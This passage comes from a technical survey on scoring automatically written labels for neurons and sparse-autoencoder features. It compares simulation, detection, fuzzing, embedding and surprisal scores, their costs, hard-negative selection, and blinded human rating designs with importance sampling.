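A low score can therefore come from the neuron, the label or the simulator. The OpenAI team explored the first possibility by looking for combinations of neurons that are easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After repeating this several times in layer 10, they reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. But the procedure maximises the score, so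 the increase doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

The simulator also makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4. GPT-4 still wrote the labels, using OpenAI's original prompt. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.12 on average, and neurons with an original score above 0.35 averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator is one likely reason. Another is that some of the neurons selected for their high original scores had scored well by luck.

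The OpenAI team checked the correlation against two other measures. One was ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations into the running model in place of the real ones and measures how much the output changes. If m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

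JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over all token positions. The numerator replaces neuron n's activations with the simulated activations s(x), and the denominator replaces them with their mean μ. The score is 1 if substituting the simulated activations leaves the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the mean. Ablation scoring does need calibration, because the model has to run on the substituted values. It also takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation instead, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

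In the other check, people preferred the labels with higher scores. This check matters because GPT-4 both wrote the labels and simulated the activations, so it could in principle have written labels that helped it predict activations but meant little to people.

### Why half the texts are top-activating

OpenAI's published scores come from ten excerpts per neuron, five top-activating and five random. Random excerpts alone would better represent ordinary text, but strong activations are so rare that a small random sample will often contain none. The correlation then depends on slight variations among weak activations, which few labels describe.

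*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied simulation scoring to SAE features, reports both top-and-random and random-only scores. It argues that random excerpts would be the true test if the sample were large enough, but that small random samples should underestimate the correlation. The random-only scores were much lower than the top-and-random ones, but SAE features scored higher than the alternatives on both, especially in the early layers.

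Atkinson and Feucht mention another reason for including top-activating excerpts. A polysemantic neuron's strongest activations are more likely than the rest to share a single meaning, so the top-and-random score shows roughly how well the method would work if polysemanticity were solved.

The cost of this design is that the sample contains few moderate activations and few hard negatives. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. If a share p of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

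$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score. A 95% chance of finding at least one "2001" would require about 3,000 random excerpts.

The example is slightly too pessimistic because the calculation leaves out the five top-activating excerpts. These might also reveal the error, since a passage that mentions 2000 may mention 2001 too. But the argument applies in full when the words a label wrongly includes rarely occur near those that activate the neuron. The same weakness appears in Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity tests, where correlation passes on the full data but fails with top-and-random sampling. A rule that ignores the label can also get some credit by predicting higher activations in the top-activating excerpts.

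The OpenAI team knew that many of their labels were too broad. According to the paper's contribution statement, Leo Gao first noticed this and also discovered a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI uses a "stop" example from later work by Gao and others to argue that simulation scoring favours recall over precision, because a simulator could predict an activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

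### An audit of high-scoring labels

To find out how much top-and-random sampling misses in practice, Huang and colleagues randomly picked 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They built a separate set of test sentences for each kind of error.

One set tests whether the neuron fires on everything the label covers. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label, then wrote a sentence containing each one. For a label about words expressing appreciation, importance or overlooking, the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect".

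The other set tests whether the neuron fires on anything else. The researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, kept the sentences around them, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fits the label. For "color-related words", it accepted "green" and "silver" but rejected "phoenix" and "grandchildren". The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, and for those labels they used exact text searches instead.

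The labels' average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the strings that fit a label did not activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated a neuron did not fit its label. The average F1 score was 0.56. The labels do contain information about their neurons, because the same labels paired with randomly chosen neurons had an F1 score of zero.

The audit counts any activation above zero, however weak, while OpenAI claimed only that these labels account for strong activations. This mismatch could lower the labels' scores, but the average F1 score rose only to 0.60 when Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose the best threshold for each neuron.

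The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores, so among the audited labels, a higher simulation score was no sign of a more accurate label. The audit included only labels with simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weaker over such a narrow range, so this result does not show that simulation scores are worthless. The audit also doesn't measure how often these labels fail on ordinary text, because a rare word that GPT-3.5 happened to list counts as much as a common one.

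Some errors suggest how to correct the label. One neuron had the label "days of the week" but also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". The days that did not activate it had no "on" before them. Both kinds of error occur because the label leaves out the preposition.

Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron responded about equally to both. At least 6 of the 100 labels they inspected had this problem with opposites. More often, a neuron fired on strings that were unrelated to its label but shared some other concept, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

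### Fine-tuned simulators

The research group Transluce later used simulation scoring in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which labelled all 458,752 neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so each received two labels, one for each sign.

An explainer wrote 25 candidate labels for each direction of a neuron, and simulation scoring picked the best. In an illustration with five candidates, a label about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. Top-and-random sampling is less of a problem for choosing among candidates than for claiming that a label is accurate, because the score only has to separate good candidates from bad ones. It can still fail to separate a correct label from one that is slightly too broad.

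Simulating so many candidates with a large model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict an activation from 0 to 10 directly at each token, without placeholders or examples in the prompt. They trained one simulator on randomly chosen candidate labels, used it to find the best label for each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on those labels.

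They also compared the automatic labels for 100 neurons with labels written by one of the authors, a human expert. The automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. When the simulator was a larger Llama model without fine-tuning, the same labels averaged 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator made more than four times as much difference as changing who wrote the labels, so scores from different simulators are not comparable.

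The human expert was also at a disadvantage. They could revise each label to improve its score, but wrote only about three versions per neuron, compared with 25 automatic ones. The fine-tuned simulator had been trained on labels from an explainer similar to the automatic one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulator may learn links between wording and activations that people cannot follow, and so give high scores to labels that are less useful to human readers. OpenAI checked its scores against human preferences because of the same concern.

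Choi and colleagues' test sample leans even further towards strong activations than OpenAI's, with 20 top-activating texts and five random ones. They say that the scores do not represent a neuron's full behaviour, and that some of the model behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. Early users also needed more precise labels. For example, some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on texts unrelated to it.

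### SAE features and the cost of scoring

SAE features pose a harder problem of scale, because a single model can have millions of them. In July 2024, EleutherAI measured what it takes to score a label on five texts by simulation, and by detection or fuzzing, which only ask for yes-or-no judgements:

| | Simulation | Detection or fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 24,075 | 778 |
| Tokens in the output | 1,598 | 12 |
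| Cost per million features, GPT-4o mini | $4,700 | $125 |
| Cost per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $96,000 | $2,540 |

At these prices, simulation costs between half a cent and ten cents per feature, about 38 times as much as the alternatives, partly because the simulator writes out an activation for every token. OpenAI's placeholder method avoids this, but it requires token probabilities, which most companies don't provide for their best models.

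Fine-tuning the simulator removes most of the cost. Transluce spent about 4.6 cents per neuron, including 1.1 cents on simulation to score 50 candidate labels. That simulation cost is roughly $230 per million labels, not much more than detection with GPT-4o mini. However, the simulator has to be trained first, and Transluce trained theirs on neurons, not SAE features.

Even if simulation took no compute, current labels may not contain enough information to predict activations token by token. In another blog post, EleutherAI tried to replace an SAE's encoder with a language model that predicts activations from the labels. The predictor identified fewer than half of the active features in arbitrary text, and the labels were not good enough for it to predict how strongly those features fired. Replacing a whole layer of a model this way severely damaged that model's performance. The damaged model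 could still sometimes write coherent text, because the predictions included most of the strongly active features. This fits the pattern in GPT-2, where labels described strong activations much better than the rest.

Parts of OpenAI's method remain in use. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* option uses OpenAI's prompts to write labels for SAE features with newer models such as GPT-4o. Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation scoring to image classifiers, where each neuron has a single activation per image to predict. For SAE features, simpler scores have become common. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the standard label score in SAEBench is the share of test sequences for which a language model correctly predicts whether the feature activates, regardless of how strongly or on which token.

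## Detection and fuzzing, which separate active from inactive text

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, although an SAE feature's activation is zero on nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label for such a feature should instead work as a binary classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They expect that predicting zero for the texts classified as inactive, and the feature's average nonzero activation for the rest, would capture most of the variance in the feature's activation.

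Whether it does depends on how much the nonzero activations vary. If they have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the feature fires rarely, even a perfect classifier accounts for only about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the variance. This is more than half only if σ is smaller than μ. The invented feature with 1,000 active texts, most of them weak, has a mean of about 1.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a perfect classifier would account for only about 40%.

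Because detection and fuzzing only separate active from inactive text, they don't test whether a label predicts how strongly a feature activates. The label "San Francisco landmarks and famous bridges" could get a perfect score for the Golden Gate Bridge feature even though it doesn't indicate that the bridge itself activates the feature most. Separating the results by activation decile shows where a label stops fitting, but not whether it predicts strength.

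### One feature, two tests

In detection, the scorer predicts whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it checks whether all the marked tokens in each text fit the label. Paulo and colleagues give the scorer five shuffled texts at a time, and it returns a list of ones and zeros.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as plain accuracy. For each text c in the test set C, let y(c) be 1 if the feature fires on at least one token and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ(c) be the scorer's answer. The score is

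$$D=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(c)=y(c)\}$$

Paulo and colleagues' prompts contain a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Like many of GPT-4's labels for neurons, it has two readings. This table gives the correct answers for detection, and the answers we would expect from a scorer that follows each reading:

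| Text | Correct | Any position | Tight end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a "tight end" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions a "defensive end" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Videos that cannot carry advertisements | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions a "tackle" and a "guard" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | **80%** | **80%** |

For fuzzing, the example has a slightly different set of texts:

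| Marked tokens | Correct | Any position | Tight end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tight end" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "about", "men" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "defensive", "to the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "running backs", "end" (in "Defensive end") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "line", "tackle", "tackle", "guard" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | **100%** | **60%** |

The broad reading does better on fuzzing because the wrong marks include words like "about" and "to the", which are unrelated to football positions. The scorer can reject the third text without deciding whether a defensive end counts. A real test needs far more than five texts.

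The difficulty of fuzzing depends on where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI's first version used 70 active texts per feature, seven from each decile. It marked the active tokens in five of every seven texts and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. Since every text activated the feature, the scorer could not use the topic to find the wrong marks, and it almost completely failed to notice them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes later versions that put the wrong marks in inactive texts. This makes the task easier, because the scorer can reject a text for being about the wrong topic, but it is a weaker test of whether the label identifies the right tokens.

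One of Paulo and colleagues' feature labels, which describes web addresses containing query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only requires the scorer to distinguish marked links from marked text that isn't a link, whereas simulation requires it to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

### When detection and fuzzing disagree

A label that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts should score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label describes verbs that connect a subject to further information, often in formal or descriptive writing, and scores 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When the word "is" is marked, the scorer can match it to the label as a linking verb. Without the marks, the scorer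 rejects some active texts and accepts inactive ones, including a sentence about preventing larger problems that ends "is better in the long run". Linking verbs are so common in English that the label hardly narrows down which texts activate the feature.

A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label has the right topic but the wrong tokens. For example, if a feature fires on the word "of" only in recipes, the label "recipes" would do well on detection but might do poorly on fuzzing, because "of" by itself has nothing to do with cooking.

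A gap between the detection and fuzzing scores on a single feature may also be noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that detection was the most stable of four scores when the scoring pipeline changed, and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change. It is therefore worth repeating both tests on new texts before rewriting the label.

### Surprisal and embedding scoring

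Paulo and colleagues also propose two scores that need no yes-or-no judgements. Each gives every text x a number s(x), which should be higher for active texts than for inactive ones. The label's score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active text x⁺ gets a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive text x⁻, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(x^+)=s(x^-)\big)$$

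Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes active texts easier to predict. A language model reads a description followed by a text, and researchers record the probability it gives to the text. They do this once with the label z and once with the uninformative description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The text's number is

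$$s(x)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid z_0)$$

The subtraction is necessary because some texts are hard to predict with any description. Suppose a label about banking raises the log probability of a text about a bank from −60 to −52 and lowers that of a recipe from −45 to −47. The recipe is still more probable, but the bank text scores +8 and the recipe −2, so the bank text correctly ranks higher.

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and measures whether it retrieves the active texts. A small model turns each text into a vector **e**(x). It also turns the label, together with an instruction to retrieve related sentences, into a vector **q**. The text's number is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

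$$s(x)=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf e(x)}{\lVert\mathbf q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf e(x)\rVert}$$

A model with 400 million parameters gave scores similar to those from one with 7 billion.

Embedding scoring can miss features that respond to a single word, because each vector summarises a whole text. One feature fires on "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The label scores 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer can pick out "plus" in a sentence about construction costs, but only 0.43 on embedding, because the sentence as a whole isn't about conjunctions. Another label describes words that connect clauses or indicate movement and progression. It scores 0.74 on embedding because most of the active texts mention movement, but 0.04 on simulation because the scorer picks the wrong words.

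Paulo and colleagues compared all the scores on 800 labels. These are the rank correlations:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation form one group, since both depend on individual tokens. Embedding and surprisal form another, probably because both respond mainly to a text's general subject. Detection correlates well with both groups. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, and based on the table, it seems best to choose them from different groups. A label that scores well on both embedding and surprisal may still give little information about which tokens matter. Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings.

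### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

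OpenAI's placeholder method is the cheaper form of simulation. Where it isn't available, simulation costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 because it needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature and uses a much cheaper model.

The cost gap is wider in practice because detection and fuzzing work about as well with Llama 70B as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more expensive. On the same labels, the median detection score was 0.74 with Llama and 0.72 with Claude, and the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with both. The simulation score rose from 0.29 with Llama to 0.33 with Claude. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of simulation with Claude to that of detection with Llama, and by that comparison simulation is more than 50 times as expensive.

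Even detection costs far more than writing the labels. At these prices, testing a million labels on 100 texts each would cost $5,880, compared with about $200 for writing them. About 70% of detection's input tokens are instructions and worked examples repeated across prompts, so using a provider that charges less for repeated text would reduce the bill.

### Telling similar features apart

A label can pass detection and still fail to distinguish its feature from others in the same SAE. Anthropic often finds clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. Its sort test measures whether a language model can tell two features apart. The model reads the strongest examples of each feature and one more text, then chooses which feature that text is more likely to activate, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

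The choice of pair determines how hard the test is. If one feature concerns chemistry and the other football, the general topic is usually enough to tell them apart. Anthropic compared SAEs using random pairs, most of which are presumably unrelated. A high score on these pairs is therefore weak evidence about the clusters that partly motivated the test. Two features from the same cluster may differ only in a detail that the examples barely reveal. Some texts also activate both features, so neither answer is clearly wrong.

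The sort test uses examples, but a test could instead show the model two labels, which would make the task impossible when two features share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. The experts' notes include distinctions that the label omits, such as "algebra contexts" for one feature and "scientific contexts" for another. Many of these features are in different layers, where repeating a label may be harmless because the model may represent the same concept at several stages.

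Detection does not penalise shared labels. If two features have the same label and fire on the same test texts, they get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature f with the k features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each similar feature g, the tester picks a text t⁺ that activates f but not g, and a text t⁻ that activates g but not f. If J(t) is the probability that a judge gives to f firing on text t, based on f's label, the score is

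$$S=\frac1k\sum_{g}P\big(J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big)$$

The label "plural nouns" should score about 0.5 when it fits both features equally well, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score much higher. There is always a correct answer because each text activates only one of the two features. McCann has not tried the score on real labels. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, scoring a label would take 64 judgements, fewer than the 200 in Paulo and colleagues' usual detection test.

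McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share its exact wording, which takes less compute. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. But rewording it as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without making the label more informative.

### Choosing the inactive texts

For detection, the inactive texts largely determine how precise a label has to be to score well. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature is labeled "bridges" and the inactive texts are random, the label will fit almost none of them, because most will be about something else. As with the label "the word 'stop'", a high score is then very weak evidence that the label is precise. Paulo and colleagues add that random texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word is unlikely to appear in them.

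Hard negatives, such as passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, make a stricter test. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* selects inactive sentences by similarity to expose labels that are too broad. Comparing embeddings is one way to find such sentences, but texts with similar embeddings may share a topic without sharing the word or grammatical pattern that activates the feature.

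EleutherAI also tried out its proposal to take hard negatives from neighbouring features. With the strongest examples of the ten nearest features, detection's balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance. Texts that activate both features make the answer key partly wrong and may explain some of the drop. Let q be their share of the neighbours' texts. If the scorer accepts a share h of the texts that activate the original feature and a share f of those that don't, the measured balanced accuracy is

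$$\tfrac12\big[1+(1-q)(h-f)\big]$$

With h at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a 25% overlap lowers the result from 90% to 80%. Overlap alone could reduce it to chance only if nearly all the neighbours' texts activated both features. Otherwise, the scorer must have accepted the neighbours' texts almost as often as the feature's own, which would mean the labels were too vague to separate them.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the overlap by using only those neighbours' texts on which the original feature is inactive. For each feature, it uses up to 50 of these texts and 50 random inactive ones, and reports the two results separately. This is better than reporting one score for a mixture, which would depend on the proportions of the two kinds of text.

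A good label can score badly even when the texts are correctly marked as active or inactive. If a pig feature has absorbed part of a mammal feature, a search for hard negatives among the mammal feature's neighbours would find texts about pigs. The label "mammals" would fail on these texts, although the fault lies in the feature. Before narrowing a label after such failures, a researcher should check whether the texts fit the concept.

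### What the public tools do now

*SAEBench*, the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs according to Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the steps. For each feature, the program collects 12 windows of 21 tokens around the strongest activations, seven sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. The explainer writes a label from 15 of the 19 windows selected for their activation, with the active tokens highlighted. The judge, GPT-4o mini by default, then receives the label and the other 14 windows without highlights, and lists those it predicts will activate the feature. The score is the judge's accuracy.

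Those 14 windows consist of ten random ones, two of the strongest and two sampled by activation. If the feature is inactive on all ten random windows, a judge that always answers "None" scores 10/14, or 71%. A label that fits only the two strongest windows scores 86%, even though it misses half of the active ones. SAEBench scores are therefore not comparable with balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%. With only four active windows, a single feature's score is also weak evidence of how much of the activation range its label covers. Averages over the benchmark's usual 1,000 features are more informative, but they don't identify which labels are reliable.

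Neuronpedia publishes fuzzing results, which according to Chen it produces with a modified copy of EleutherAI's original code. A typical test for a GPT-2 feature has 20 active and five inactive windows, each 17 tokens long, with the active windows centred on the strongest activation. Under balanced accuracy, a mistake on one inactive window lowers the score by ten percentage points, four times as much as a mistake on an active one. Newer tests on Gemma features use 127-token windows, with the strongest activation anywhere in the window. The longer windows give the scorer more context, but in both versions the number of marks differs between active and inactive windows, which can reveal which windows are active.

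## Human ratings with the answer hidden

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores usually depend on how a language model reads a label, but labels are meant for people. Researchers therefore also ask people to judge labels, or to check that a model's judgements make sense. But a rater who knows the expected answer is likely to find it in the text. Hiding the answer, called blinding, reduces this bias.

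### What raters should not know

Suppose a rater has to decide whether the sentence "She paused at the crossing" fits the label "stopping". If the rater already knows whether the feature fires on this sentence, they will probably say yes if it does and no if it doesn't. The ratings would then match the activations even if the label were useless. This bias is greatest for vague labels, since they leave the most room for interpretation.

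| Hidden from the rater | Bias that this removes |
|---|---|
| Whether, and how strongly, the text activates the feature | Reading the label generously for active texts and strictly for inactive ones |
| Who or what wrote the label, or which network the feature comes from | Favouring the method that the rater expects or wants to win |
| Whether the item is a control with a known answer | Taking more care over controls than over the rest |

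*SAEExplainer* hides both the activations and the source of the label from raters. A rater reads the label and two similar texts, then judges which one activates the feature. Three raters each judged 50 features. Someone guessing at random would get 25 right on average, and any score from 18 to 32 would be unsurprising, so one rater's score can't distinguish two methods of similar quality.

Early SAE research already used blind ratings. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, a member of Bricken's team rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater scored 412 activation intervals, spread over the whole range, on how well they fit a single hypothesis. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The median feature interval scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The blinding was probably imperfect, because a neuron that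 fires on a jumble of topics is easy to recognise as a neuron.

In a double-blind study for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked raters to judge features from gated and standard SAEs without knowing which kind each came from. Gated SAEs use separate computations for whether a feature fires and how strongly. The raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable. Both studies compared kinds of units, so neither shows whether a particular published label is accurate.

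### Why top examples test only label recall

Hiding the answer from raters doesn't help if they see the wrong texts. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), for example, paid online workers saw a summary of each concept with its three top-activating examples, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the examples were in meaning. This rating measures whether the strongest examples belong together. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that most rating studies of neuron labels use only the most activating inputs, and therefore measure only label recall.

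The feature is active on every text the raters see, so they can't notice when a label is too broad. Adding more raters doesn't help, since all of them would agree that the overly broad label "the word 'stop'" fits the strongest examples of EleutherAI's "don't stop" feature. Their ratings also measure recall only at the top of the activation range.

### A small study with hidden controls

Tian and colleagues used human ratings to check their measure of feature sensitivity. Some features had failed to fire on texts that a language model wrote to resemble their activating examples, and the question was whether the features or the texts were at fault. In each of 102 items, a rater saw several activating examples of a feature and one new text. The rater called the new text "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated", without knowing which of three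 categories it came from:

| Category of the new text | Items | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activates this feature (positive control) | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable", 96% at least "closely related" |
| Generated for a random other feature (negative control) | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

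In the positive controls, raters judged real activating texts indistinguishable only slightly more often than generated ones, so the 79% doesn't imply that a fifth of the generated texts were defective. The negative controls show that raters weren't approving everything.

The percentages correspond to 49 of 62 texts and 20 of 24. With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of the generated texts to 22 points in favour of the real ones, so the study can't show that the two kinds are equally good. Measuring the difference to within 5 points would take about 470 texts of each kind. But the data do support the weaker claim that Tian and colleagues need, which is that bad writing doesn't explain most of the failures. For instance, the share of unrelated texts is very unlikely to be above 9%.

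The negative controls are too easy, and a bigger sample would not fix that. A text written for a random other feature is usually about something else, so rejecting it takes little attention. Suppose a feature fires only on "don't stop" and the generated text contains "please stop". A rater who overlooks the "don't" would call the text indistinguishable, and the writer's mistake would be blamed on the feature. Using near misses as controls would show how often raters overlook such details.

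Two other choices limit the result. The study used only features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, because these are easier to judge and low sensitivity is most surprising in them. One author also helped with the annotation. An author who has read many generated texts may recognise their style even when the category is hidden, so outside raters would be safer.

### Choosing what raters see

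Measuring both of a label's errors requires raters to judge inputs from the whole dataset, which is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues' paper, reduces this cost for neurons in image classifiers. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. They didn't see the neuron's activations, so they couldn't adjust their answers to match them.

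The score is the correlation between the neuron's activation aᵢ on each image and the presence cᵢ of the concept. If a bar means that a quantity has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation, the correlation over N images is an average of products:

$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

Computing the activations takes little compute, but the concept labels come from people. At $0.004 per rating, having three people rate all 50,000 images in the dataset costs $600 for a single label. A small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it, which leaves the correlation undefined.

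Importance sampling draws the informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. The estimate varies least if the probability of drawing an image is proportional to |āᵢc̄ᵢ|, the size of its contribution to the sum. This can't be done exactly, because cᵢ is what the raters are supposed to find out. The researchers therefore substitute a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They call this model-guided importance sampling. The probability of drawing image i is

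$$q_i=0.8\,q_i^{\text{SigLIP}}+0.2\cdot\frac1N,\qquad q_i^{\text{SigLIP}}\propto|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}}|$$

and the estimate from a sample S of n images is

$$\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/N}{q_i}$$

An image 100 times as likely to be sampled as under random sampling gets a hundredth of the weight. The uniform part of qᵢ gives every image a chance of being selected, including those where SigLIP missed the concept, and prevents any weight from exceeding 5. The mean and standard deviation of cᵢ must also be estimated from the sample, with the same weights.

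On average, this method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. The saving depends heavily on SigLIP, however. *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP recognises the relevant concept, measured by AUROC, and gives the average relative error in the estimated correlation with 180 images:

| SigLIP's AUROC | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
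|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

The method helps most with concepts that SigLIP already recognises almost perfectly, where human raters add the least. Guided sampling provides almost no benefit where SigLIP does little better than chance. Sampling by activation alone, with probabilities based on the square of āᵢ, is less accurate overall but still much better than random sampling, and it requires no second model. For a feature in a language model, a cheap language model could presumably replace SigLIP.

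### Combining unreliable ratings

The Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of three such raters is wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, majority voting over the whole dataset would produce more than 100 false detections for every real one when a concept appears in one image in a thousand.

The second technique, Bayesian rating aggregation, takes into account how rare the concept is. Let β be the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has rated it, and η the error rate. If y of m raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

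$$P=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}+(1-\beta)\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With β at 0.05 and η at 0.23, the probability P is 66% when all three votes are yes and only 15% when two are. Majority voting would count the image as certain in both cases. The researchers use P as the value of cᵢ, so a doubtful image counts for less. They can also replace the constant β with SigLIP's estimate for each image, so that the result combines human and machine judgement.

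This technique reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. A study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

### Which labelling methods came out best

The study compared five ways of labelling neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. An automated evaluation with SigLIP had selected these five from a larger group. Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, restricted here to one concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect also picks a concept with the help of a model that matches images to text, and INVERT searches among the dataset's own categories. DnD and MAIA use language models to write freer descriptions. These are the average correlations over both classifiers:

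| Method | Same β for every image | β from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| DnD | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

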